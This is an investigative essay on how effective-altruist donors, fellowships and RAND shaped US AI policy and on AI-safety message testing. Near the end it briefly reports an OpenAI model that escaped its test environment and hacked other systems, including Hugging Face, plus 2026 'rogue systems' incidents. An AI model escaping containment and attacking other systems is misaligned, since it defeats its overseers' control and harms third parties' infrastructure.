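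This does not mean that anyone told the fellows what to write. Selecting people with similar views can produce agreement by itself, and that may explain what Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, saw. She told Politico that the effective altruists were "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore "much more coordinated" than their opponents. The opponents also coordinated, openly and in a perfectly normal way. That September the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives had held a joint briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, with Senator Cory Booker in the audience.

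The critics in the article were insiders too. Raji had attended the Senate forum in September, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Venkatasubramanian called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction" and asked what the claims were based on and how likely they were to come true. Those were fair questions, but Bordelon quoted no scientist who tried to answer them, so readers learned a lot about who paid the people who were worried but almost nothing about their reasons.

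### Who would gain from licences

Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, had recently proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Both complaints about the network applied to licensing, because people who feared catastrophe supported it and the leading companies might profit from it.

Raji said that only "a subset of companies" could cope with a licensing regime, so licences would strengthen existing monopolies. OpenAI and Anthropic would be among those companies, and both had ties to Moskovitz. Experts funded by Open Philanthropy who pushed for licences would then be helping companies close to their funder, whether they meant to or not. Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who may do "risky" work would favour the companies already in the lead.

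Levine argued the opposite. He wrote that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources, like OpenAI and Anthropic". He argued that start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they build less dangerous systems and so would not need a licence.

The two sides had different competitors in mind. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year and applies only to models that cost over $100 million to train. A ten-person start-up that works with small models pays nothing, so Levine is right about it. But a company that has raised $300 million and wants to train its first large model has to pay the same $20 million as OpenAI from a far smaller budget. It may also wait months for permission while OpenAI goes on selling. Raji is right about this second company, which OpenAI has more reason to fear.

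The location of the threshold also matters a lot. The Blumenthal–Hawley outline covered general-purpose models of GPT-4's class, but also models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which much smaller firms build. Levine's exemption for small companies did not fit the outline very well.

The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, as Raji's argument would predict, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written on Twitter in June that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Clark accepted Raji's economic argument and opposed a rule that would apparently have favoured his own company. His comment, which Bordelon mentioned in a single sentence, is only one post by one founder, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was using friends in Washington to get licences.

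In 2024 Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a "loosely coordinated campaign" by IBM and Meta, joined by the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, against strict rules for advanced AI. These firms evidently did not expect such rules to benefit big technology companies in general, though they may have feared that the rules would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress did not pass the licensing plan, so neither Raji's prediction nor Levine's was tested.

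### The fellows paid by Google and Microsoft

Seven weeks later, in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Bordelon (2023) applied the same scrutiny to companies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a nonprofit that has sent scientists to work in government for fifty years, had used money from five technology companies to set up a "rapid response cohort" of AI fellows for the Senate.

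The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised that company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. He put it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023 and then wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies. The programme existed within about two months. Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative. OpenAI agreed that he had not acted on its behalf, and Microsoft declined to comment.

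| | Horizon fellows | AAAS rapid response cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Open Philanthropy; share of Horizon's budget not given | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, about 35%; the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals |
| Number | More than a dozen, including think tanks and agencies | Six, all in the Senate |
| Offices in Congress | Heinrich, Rounds, Young, Blumenthal; Senate Commerce and House Science committees | Heinrich, Rounds, Wyden, Cassidy, Kelly; Senate Banking Committee |
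| Stated safeguards | No active role for Open Philanthropy in selection or placement; hosts supervise | No company influence on the choice of fellows or offices |

By Stretton's standard, the AAAS cohort was the clearer conflict of interest, because OpenAI and Google were themselves helping to pay for Senate staff who worked on AI rules. Critics of Horizon had to argue from its funder's investments and friendships. Stretton said much the same about both programmes, and compared the AAAS arrangement to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. AAAS did tell Bordelon what share of the money came from companies, while Zwetsloot had not given him a comparable figure for Horizon.

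The cohort was already public before Politico wrote about it. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a law firm's notice from 5 September, lists the fellows' Senate offices and some of their former employers, including Microsoft, Meta and Google. It names AAAS as the administrator but does not mention the companies' money, so an aide who relied on it would have known roughly as much about the funding as one who had heard only the name Horizon.

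Horizon also gave AAAS $150,000 from what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds" to help start the cohort. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Impala's summary of Horizon's own grants, lists that payment alongside $240,000 for TechCongress. An organisation intent on monopolising the advice Congress received about AI would have had little reason to fund two rival fellowships.

TechCongress had the strictest rules of the three. It began with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but by 2023 it refused corporate donations. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that an applicant wanting to work only on AI was "a red flag". Horizon looked for people with that focus. A generalist is less likely to come with a cause to promote, though an office that urgently needs someone who understands AI may prefer a specialist.

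Almost everyone in both articles agreed that such programmes exist because Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and pays too little to keep technical staff. Zwetsloot said he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who had one of the AAAS fellows, called outside fellowships an "essential pathway" for offices short of money and said the senator wanted Congress to have more of its own. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, pointed out that fellows usually leave after a year or two and take their knowledge with them.

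### Horizon since 2023

In 2025 the Washington Examiner returned to Horizon, this time over export controls on advanced chips. Many effective altruists support these controls because they want to keep the most powerful AI hardware from China. The newspaper found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's site mentioned the controls. One had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched the controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay on.

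These profiles are firmer evidence than anything Bordelon had about bills, because Horizon itself described what the fellows did. The Examiner's third case is weaker. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had contributed. National security hawks had wanted such controls for their own reasons, so a Republican senator could have proposed the bill without an effective altruist's influence.

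The Examiner also reused Stretton's 2023 remark about the AI industry inserting its staffers into Congress. That remark fits export controls badly, because tighter controls reduce sales for Nvidia, the industry's main chip supplier. An unnamed person close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and the Examiner noted that some had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. It counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

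Fellows may have more influence after the fellowship than during it. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, everyone who had completed the programme so far had stayed in policy or public service. Kosar's complaint about fellows who leave applies less to a programme like that. But because fellows stay, the funder's choice of people can matter for years after it stops paying them.

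The question Zwetsloot left unanswered has become harder to answer from public records. The Examiner reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, but Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists total revenue of only $4.35 million for that year. Both figures could be right if Horizon had recorded a multi-year grant as revenue in an earlier year, and its assets of $11.9 million would be consistent with that. If so, Open Philanthropy's donors were still paying for most of Horizon's work when Bordelon asked.

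Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable as the largest gifts to Horizon for 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends a gift and the fund appears in the tax filing as the giver. Moskovitz and Tuna may have supplied all of this money or none of it. Granted AI's *Horizon Institute For Public Service* gives Horizon's latest reported revenue as $13.1 million. Horizon told the Examiner that it had many donors from across the ideological spectrum.

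The Horizon Institute for Public Service says it accepts no government or corporate funding, according to fundsforNGOs, and it excludes lobbying and campaign work from the grants in its career programme. The ban on corporate funding meets part of Stretton's objection, but it does not cover a wealthy individual with shares in an AI company, the case Bordelon had described. US law does not require a public charity to name its donors publicly, so a Senate office that wants to know who is paying for its fellow has to ask Horizon.

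## Politico on RAND and President Biden's AI order

On 15 December 2023, Bordelon reported in Politico that staff at RAND had helped to write the AI executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October. RAND is a large nonprofit research organisation that works mainly for the US government, and it had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Bordelon relied on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and on an AI researcher he did not name, and RAND confirmed that its staff had taken part. This was much better evidence than he had two months earlier, when he found no proof that a Horizon fellow had drafted a bill. No other report from 2023 connected the network so directly to an official rule.

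### What RAND staff drafted

The recording came from an all-hands meeting in October. Days before Biden signed the order, Jason Matheny, RAND's president and chief executive, acknowledged that RAND had helped draft it, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024). Cruz also repeated Politico's finding that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and his colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. The news aggregator Best of AI, in its summary of the article, lists the reporting requirements for powerful AI systems among the provisions RAND put forward.

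RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, did not dispute RAND's role in drafting the order. He said that RAND researches important topics and then shares its research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, according to Cruz.

In a passage quoted by the opinion site Liberty Nation, the unnamed researcher objected that RAND had become an "influence operation" because it was the "initial recommender for key provisions". In the researcher's view, a "technical assistance operation" would only have helped the administration draft and carry out its own priorities.

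RAND and this critic therefore agreed on the main fact and disagreed about what to call it. If a White House official asked how the government could find out who is training dangerous models, and RAND suggested that companies report their largest training runs, RAND would be the first to recommend the rule, but it would also be giving the help the official wanted. If RAND took a finished text to an official who had never considered the subject, "influence" would be the better word. The emails between RAND and the White House from the summer of 2023 would be better evidence of what happened than either label.

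A president can issue an executive order without publishing a draft, inviting comments, or naming the outsiders who helped with it. Bordelon therefore gave the public information it probably would not have had otherwise.

### What companies had to report

Under section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies that were developing the largest general-purpose models, or intended to, had to tell the government about:

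- Training. They had to report planned and current training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers.
- Model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies had to report who owned and held them, and how they kept them from being stolen.
- Safety tests. Companies had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The tests covered help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

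Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

Until the Commerce Department set its own limits, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the limit was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The limit for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running continuously at that rate, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so very few companies had to worry about the general limit in 2023.

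These provisions only required companies to report information. A company did not need permission to start a training run, and section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop it. The test for self-replication comes closest to the fear behind the extinction statement, while bioterrorism and hacking had worried national security officials for decades.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Open Philanthropy made at least three gifts to RAND in 2023 and kept funding it afterwards. Matheny could spend all the money at his discretion.

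| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| May 2023 | $10 million, later listed as $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |

Politico wrote in October that the April money was for research on "potential risks from advanced AI", which is the name of one of Open Philanthropy's programme areas. Good Ventures' grant record, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, gives a broader purpose, and Matheny himself chose the training programme and the research fund. Open Philanthropy later listed the May gift as $14 million on its own page, perhaps because it had added to the original sum.

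Bordelon's figure of more than $15 million matches the April and May gifts alone. It apparently leaves out the gift that Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records for the month Biden signed the order. That gift brings the 2023 total to between $26 million and $30 million.

RAND did not depend on this money to survive. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* lists total revenue of $501.7 million for the year to 30 September 2023, so the $15.5 million from April and May was about 3.1 percent. RAND's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which counts income differently, gives $467.2 million, making the share 3.3 percent. Using the higher figure for the biosecurity gift raises the share to about 4 percent. Federal agencies, by contrast, supplied 88 percent of RAND's US revenue from contracts and grants.

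The gifts were worth more to Matheny than these percentages suggest, because a RAND contract normally pays for a particular study and he cannot spend that money on anything else. The April and May gifts together exceeded the $14.8 million in total contributions RAND had recorded the previous year. A chief executive with that much discretionary money can start new programmes without waiting for an agency to order a study.

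### From the grants to the rule

Bordelon reports that Open Philanthropy, which wants governments to guard against catastrophes caused by AI, gave RAND more than $15 million in the spring. By the autumn, RAND staff had drafted a rule that served this aim. These facts are right, but they show that Open Philanthropy shaped the rule only if RAND would have drafted something different, or nothing, without the money.

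Matheny's history makes that hard to believe. In 2007, four years before Open Philanthropy began, he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He later worked at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and became the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He then oversaw policy on technology and national security in Biden's White House, where Alstott worked alongside him. Good Ventures cites this record, including the White House job, as a reason for the April gift, so the funder evidently chose Matheny for work he was already doing.

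Open Philanthropy had supported Matheny before the RAND gifts. It gave CSET $55 million ahead of the center's launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The money paid for an institution where Matheny and people he hired could develop his opinions into policy, though it was not the source of those opinions.

White House officials also had their own reasons for wanting the reports. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights and share information about risks with governments. Section 4.2 of the order made much of this a legal duty. The administration was therefore already interested in the subject without RAND's prompting, though it may well have needed help with thresholds and definitions. RAND was an obvious place to get that help, since the government already paid it for research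 and two of its experts had recently worked at the White House.

This explanation is uncomfortable because former officials get a hearing that other experts do not, and a civil rights group with equally good ideas may never see a draft of the order. Matheny and Alstott would have had that advantage even if Open Philanthropy had given RAND no money.

The gifts also let RAND's chief executive decide how to use the money. This is evidence against funder direction, because a donor who wanted to decide what RAND wrote would not normally allow it. Hiday told Politico in October that the gifts had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that "strict guidelines" prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. Such guidelines can stop a donor from editing a report, but not from paying for more work by people whose views it likes.

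Open Philanthropy may have influenced the order by funding RAND's drafting. If the April research fund paid for the weeks that RAND staff spent on drafts, the White House got more text, sooner, from people who worried about catastrophic risk. RAND could clear this up by saying which budget paid for their time. After the order, Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to the centre that Alstott directed, which shows that the funder liked his work but not that it had commissioned any.

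Matheny's seat at Anthropic deserved at least as much attention as the grants. In September 2023, while the White House was preparing the order, he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic was among the few companies likely to need to report under section 4.2, and Best of AI's summary includes Matheny among those involved in the drafting. Hiday said that RAND had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". But a trustee with no financial interest still has responsibilities to the company. RAND would have done better to keep him away from the drafts or explain publicly why it had not.

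### Alstott's proposal and the final order

Months before the order, Alstott wrote a detailed proposal for licences that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. On 19 April 2023 he emailed it to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations established by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, saying he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Open Philanthropy made its $5.5 million gift the same month. Alstott must have written the proposal before the money could do much to fund it, though RAND may have known that a gift was coming.

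In the email, Alstott called the document "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it and his authorship "off the public internet". Hiday confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final. People often ask for discretion about a draft, but Alstott sent this one to forty staffers he wanted to persuade, which is a wide audience for an unfinished document. People outside Congress who might have opposed licences had no chance to respond to it.

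The email could also have been evidence of joint planning, since one organisation sent a draft to another. But the recipients belonged to a different billionaire's network, and there is no sign that they agreed to help.

Biden's order did not include the licensing that Alstott proposed. Raji's objection that licensing would entrench the leading companies is therefore much weaker against the order, which only required large developers to file reports.

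RAND may still have wanted licences. Matheny had recommended them in evidence to the House Science Committee on 22 June. His written statement, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), had a title no more alarming than that of a typical government report. A president would probably have needed a new law from Congress to create a licensing system, whereas he could demand information under an existing one. The order may show how far Biden thought his powers extended, and we can't tell from it whether he rejected RAND's advice.

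The order is closer to what Alstott told the Senate. On 19 September he testified to a Homeland Security subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially those involving biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Six weeks later the order set its much lower threshold for biological models and required developers to report tests of whether their models could help with such weapons. Section 4.4 added a study of AI and biosecurity by the National Academies and a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Cruz later claimed that the order adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations.

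If Cruz is right, the match supports Bordelon's account of who did the drafting, because Alstott would naturally have told senators much the same as he told the White House. But it is little evidence of who influenced Alstott. Some of the biological policy was also older than RAND's drafts. The order told officials to build the screening system on "existing United States Government guidance" where appropriate, so the government had already worked on the problem.

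### Objections inside RAND and in Congress

At RAND's October all-hands meeting, an employee worried that the connection with Open Philanthropy could damage RAND's reputation for rigour and objectivity, according to the news aggregator CryptoRank. The concern was reasonable even if no donor had ever changed a sentence, because RAND advises administrations of both parties and loses much of its value if one of them thinks its advice comes from a donor's movement. CryptoRank also reported that Hiday did not directly address the question of objectivity when Politico raised it in December.

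Six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, made a different complaint on 14 December, the day before Bordelon's article. They wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. NIST was setting up an AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that the committee leaders wanted details of the institute's funding methods and oversight.

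The office of Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat and one of the six, published extracts in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). The members complained that findings in AI safety research are "often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from answering expert criticism. They noted that researchers disagree even about the field's scope and definitions. They asked NIST to award money transparently, hold grantees to the usual scientific standards and brief them on its plans.

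The extracts do not mention RAND. Politico reported on 26 December that the warning concerned a planned grant to RAND. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) then presented the letter as a sign of worry about RAND's influence. The members' own complaint is about the research, and a weak paper would be no better if its author gave up a grant. Their complaint is more useful than the worry about RAND's influence, because anyone can check it by reading the research and seeing whether it was independently reviewed.

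RAND also had its own interest in the order. The order created work for NIST, whose guidance companies' red-team reports had to follow, and NIST was considering giving RAND a research grant. An organisation that helps write a rule and then earns money from carrying it out has a conflict of interest, whoever its donors are. It is unclear whether NIST made the grant.

The letter is also evidence that the network's power had limits, since having a Horizon fellow on staff did not make the House Science Committee an ally. The committee had told Politico about the fellow in October. Two months later, its leaders from both parties signed the letter, one of the sharpest official criticisms of AI safety research so far.

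### Ben Buchanan's hiring and the end of the order

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported on new documents that the newspaper had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They concern Matheny's time in the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022, when he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law Politico had cited for the Horizon fellowships.

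Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his work, whereas Horizon paid its fellows from donations. The Examiner argued that he had a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had provided almost all the funding for CSET, his previous employer, and Moskovitz was an investor in Anthropic. Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions.

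That falls far short of showing that anyone acted for Anthropic, which was a new company when Buchanan joined the White House. The Examiner itself warned that ties to CSET did not mean CSET's donors were dictating anyone's opinions. Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Biden and Trump had both used the law to hire AI experts.

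His reply is convincing on legality and on who gave him orders, but it does not explain how Matheny came to choose someone from the centre he had founded, or whether he considered anyone else. The documents add nothing to Bordelon's account of how RAND helped with the 2023 order. They confirm that Matheny was recruiting people to work on AI policy in the White House two years before Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND.

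President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, which removed the basis for the reporting rules that RAND had helped to draft. Trump signed a new order in June 2026. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, compares the two. Trump's order invites companies to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. Companies that accept give officials access to the model itself, whereas Biden's order required only reports about it. Models had become far more capable by then, which may explain why the administration wanted to examine them after scrapping Biden's order.

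## Reports on message testing, new think tanks and registered lobbyists

Fellows and think-tank staff worked in offices, largely out of public view, but other groups warned about AI publicly by buying billboards, publishing polls and registering lobbyists. Weiss-Blatt, Matsakis and Bordelon reported on these groups between October 2023 and February 2024. Most of the groups stated their aims openly, but their size and donors were harder to establish.

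### The surveys behind "The AI Panic Campaign"

Weiss-Blatt's two posts of October 2023 were about small groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory. The Campaign, founded by Nik Samoylov, wanted a moratorium on making AI more capable. The Observatory, a Dutch organisation, tries to make the public aware of existential risks. Both had surveyed the public to find out what persuades people. Ben's Bites gives her main example, that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. She argued that the groups first inflated the threat in the media and then asked governments for severe restrictions, and that Britain's AI summit was their next target.

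Samoylov had announced the testing himself. In a 2023 newsletter that a supporter reposted on an effective altruist forum, Campaign for AI Safety described his plan for a handbook on how to communicate existential risk and call for a moratorium. He invited readers to add "narratives that can convince people" to the next survey.

In one round of tests, Campaign for AI Safety looked for a better phrase than "godlike AI", which older people disliked. It scored each phrase on how agreeable people found it and how much concern it caused. "Superintelligent AI species" was more agreeable than "godlike AI" but less concerning, and the reverse was true of "uncontrollable AI" and "killer AI". No similar phrase beat "godlike AI" on both measures, so the campaign kept it as "a decent working term", especially for younger audiences. The newsletter gave neither a sample size nor scores, so readers could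 not tell whether the differences were large or due to chance.

The Existential Risk Observatory tested published news articles and videos. It recruited people through Prolific, a website that finds survey participants, and asked them the same questions about human extinction before and after each person read or watched one item.

| Data collected | Participants | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
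| December 2022 | 500, in the US and the Netherlands | Average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century | 13.5% | 20.3% |
| April 2023 | 300, in the US | Share saying yes to a six-month pause by AI laboratories | 24% | 39% |
| April 2023 | 300, in the US | Share saying yes to a government moratorium if the laboratories did not pause | 22% | 35% |

In its first study, the Existential Risk Observatory also found that videos changed people's estimates more than articles did. Its second study, with 350 participants, compared seven items from different outlets. It counted the people who, after seeing an item, ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time. They made up 52 percent of those who saw The Economist's item and about 30 percent of those who saw Fox News's. But only 50 people saw each item, so The Economist's lead over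 the three items at 48 percent was two people.

These studies are weak evidence that the media had changed anyone's mind for long. They had no comparison group that read about something else, and a person who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity will probably mention AI when asked a few minutes later what could wipe out humanity. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledged that it had measured only short-term effects. It also miscalculated the growth in the share of people who named AI before seeing any item, which rose from 6.9 percent in December to 12.3 percent in April, an increase of 78 percent rather than the 178 percent it reported.

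The samples were also a poor guide to Republican opinion. When the Existential Risk Observatory published its results on a pause, a forum user warned that 74 percent of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and asked whether 300 people were enough. The group replied, correctly, that a small sample can detect a large change, but a larger sample would not have corrected the political imbalance.

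### What message testing proves

Neither group mentions the other in its accounts of the tests, so the surveys are not evidence of joint planning. Samoylov did organise openly with other activists. His newsletter advertised a shared online workspace called "AGI Moratorium HQ", which had more than 160 members, and promoted protests by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

Weiss-Blatt had a better case on the choice of words. The campaign tested how agreeable a phrase was and how much concern it caused, but neither score measures accuracy. "Godlike" was a poor description of any AI system in 2023, though Samoylov was warning about future ones. But a group that cared only about spreading fear would have chosen "killer AI", which caused more concern. The campaign apparently passed over that phrase because people found it less agreeable.

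The campaign believed that superintelligent AI would be dangerous, so "dangerous AI" and "superintelligent AI" are compatible messages. Emphasising one to Republicans and the other to Democrats is ordinary electioneering. It would be dishonest to tell the two parties things that cannot both be true.

Opponents of restrictions also test messages, so if Samoylov's testing was manipulation, theirs is too. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 66 percent of Americans preferred policies limiting rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred policies allowing it. It then tested the argument that limits might let China take the lead in AI, and advised, under the heading "How to use this data", that this threat "can soften support for restrictions".

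Later tests suggest that the extinction message was not very persuasive. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, and extinction was the weakest theme. They argued that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. In a newsletter post shown in Reletter's listing, *AI PANIC*, Weiss-Blatt similarly wrote that campaigners had spent years on extinction narratives "that failed to resonate with the public". If so, the 2023 tests had not given the people who ran them much power over public opinion.

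The Existential Risk Observatory reported in 2026 that 34 percent of Americans named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The report's author guessed that the latest rise was due to rapid progress in AI and to that summer's incidents with rogue systems, which the media covered heavily, and did not list slogans as a cause.

Campaigners have since learned to put catastrophe last. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions on dials. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story in three stages:

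1. Current problems, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children.
2. Emerging problems, illustrated by the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI platform Hugging Face.
3. Future catastrophe.

This approach makes Weiss-Blatt's suspicion more reasonable than it was in 2023. An organisation that mainly fears extinction but talks about data centres because they test well is leaving out its real reason for speaking. The story Engagious recommends reaches catastrophe eventually, so an audience that hears all of it will know about that fear, but a thirty-second advertisement might stop after the first stage.

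### How large the campaigners were

When Samoylov announced his message tests, Campaign for AI Safety had $2,073.24 in its account and was spending more than that each week. It was running a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, in northern Australia, and later put up billboards in San Francisco. It must have raised more money by late summer, because it commissioned a poll from Roy Morgan, an established Australian company. According to the campaign, the poll found that 57 percent of Australians thought AI created more problems than it solved. Several news outlets covered the results.

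Its British supporters had less success. A parliamentary petition for a worldwide moratorium had 40 signatures according to one newsletter and 48 according to a later one, short of the 10,000 needed for a government response. In the later newsletter, Campaign for AI Safety (2023) asked readers to pay for advertisements in London before the summit, which Weiss-Blatt described as the campaigners' next target.

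The Existential Risk Observatory also started small. In 2021 it placed two articles in Dutch newspapers. Seven others appeared that year without its help, and the Observatory reported that it had increased coverage by 29 percent.

Samoylov's newsletters could be quoted as evidence that the campaign was powerful. When Sunak promised to look at existential risk, the campaign congratulated the Cambridge researcher David Krueger and the Center for AI Safety on "this achievement". In September it called the new proposals in Washington and London "a testament to tireless advocacy". But campaigners who need donations have a reason to exaggerate their own influence, and their critics have a reason to exaggerate it too. The campaign also complained that none of the proposals would do what it wanted, which was to prevent or delay superintelligent AI.

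Effective altruists disagreed about such campaigns. When the supporter who reposted Samoylov's newsletter declared that the debate over mass outreach was over, another forum user, though excited about the message testing, called the statement hostile and warned that clumsy campaigning could damage later efforts. People following a common plan would presumably have agreed beforehand on whether to do mass outreach.

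### Half a billion dollars and later totals

Weiss-Blatt's best-known finding is her estimate, published in Techdirt in December 2023, that effective altruist funders had given half a billion dollars since 2014 to work on existential risk from AI. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy. The other funders she named were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future Fund of FTX, Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency company. She used the funders' websites and public grant databases, and left out money for work on privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs.

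The total is plausible. Matsakis had counted more than $330 million from Open Philanthropy alone two months earlier, about two-thirds of Weiss-Blatt's figure.

However, the half billion covers a whole field over more than nine years, an average of about $55 million a year, and she did not separate research from advocacy. If she included them, a quarter of the total would be Open Philanthropy's $97 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a university think tank, and its $30 million for OpenAI, a company that many of the campaigners wanted to restrain. Samoylov was asking forum readers for donations, though someone who reads about the slogans and then about the half billion may imagine a public relations campaign with a budget of that size.

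In a post on X, saved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt said that her original total of $500 million and a later count of $883 million had both left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Including it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, respectively. By November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported her figure as more than $1 billion, from a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. By then, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, was citing her research.

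The larger totals combine the original figure, which counted grants to organisations working on AI risk, with the $665 million gift of cryptocurrency to one institute, which had not necessarily spent it. If the institute passes some of the money on to groups already in the count, those dollars are counted twice. Weiss-Blatt's statement in Techdirt that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90 percent of the institute's funds could be true of some years, but not of the institute's whole history if another donor gave it $665 million.

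Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, said the half billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives if donors had spent it on malaria, which works out at $5,000 a life. He was objecting to the donors' priorities, and his objection would be just as strong if every group had been independent and open about its funding.

Weiss-Blatt also has institutional ties. In May 2024 she published a paper on the "AI technopanic" with co-authors from the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, two think tanks that favour light regulation of new technology. These ties do not make her figures wrong, just as a grant from Open Philanthropy does not make a safety researcher wrong.

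### Three think tanks with different money

Matsakis' report for Semafor on 20 October 2023 covered several new groups in Washington, most of them with links to effective altruism. Three had similar aims and confusingly similar names, but they did not share a funder as far as anyone knew:

- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was the only one of the three with a documented link to Open Philanthropy's money. Rethink Priorities, which funded it, had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance.
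- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had money from its co-founder, Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company that treats addiction. He told Matsakis that he was funding it entirely by himself.
- The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Its founder, Daniel Colson, had previously started a cryptocurrency company.

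Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruist student group at Harvard, and Colson had co-directed a project to create such groups at every college, although he was now trying to distance himself from the movement. These histories help explain why both men worried about advanced AI, but they are not evidence that the two planned anything together in 2023.

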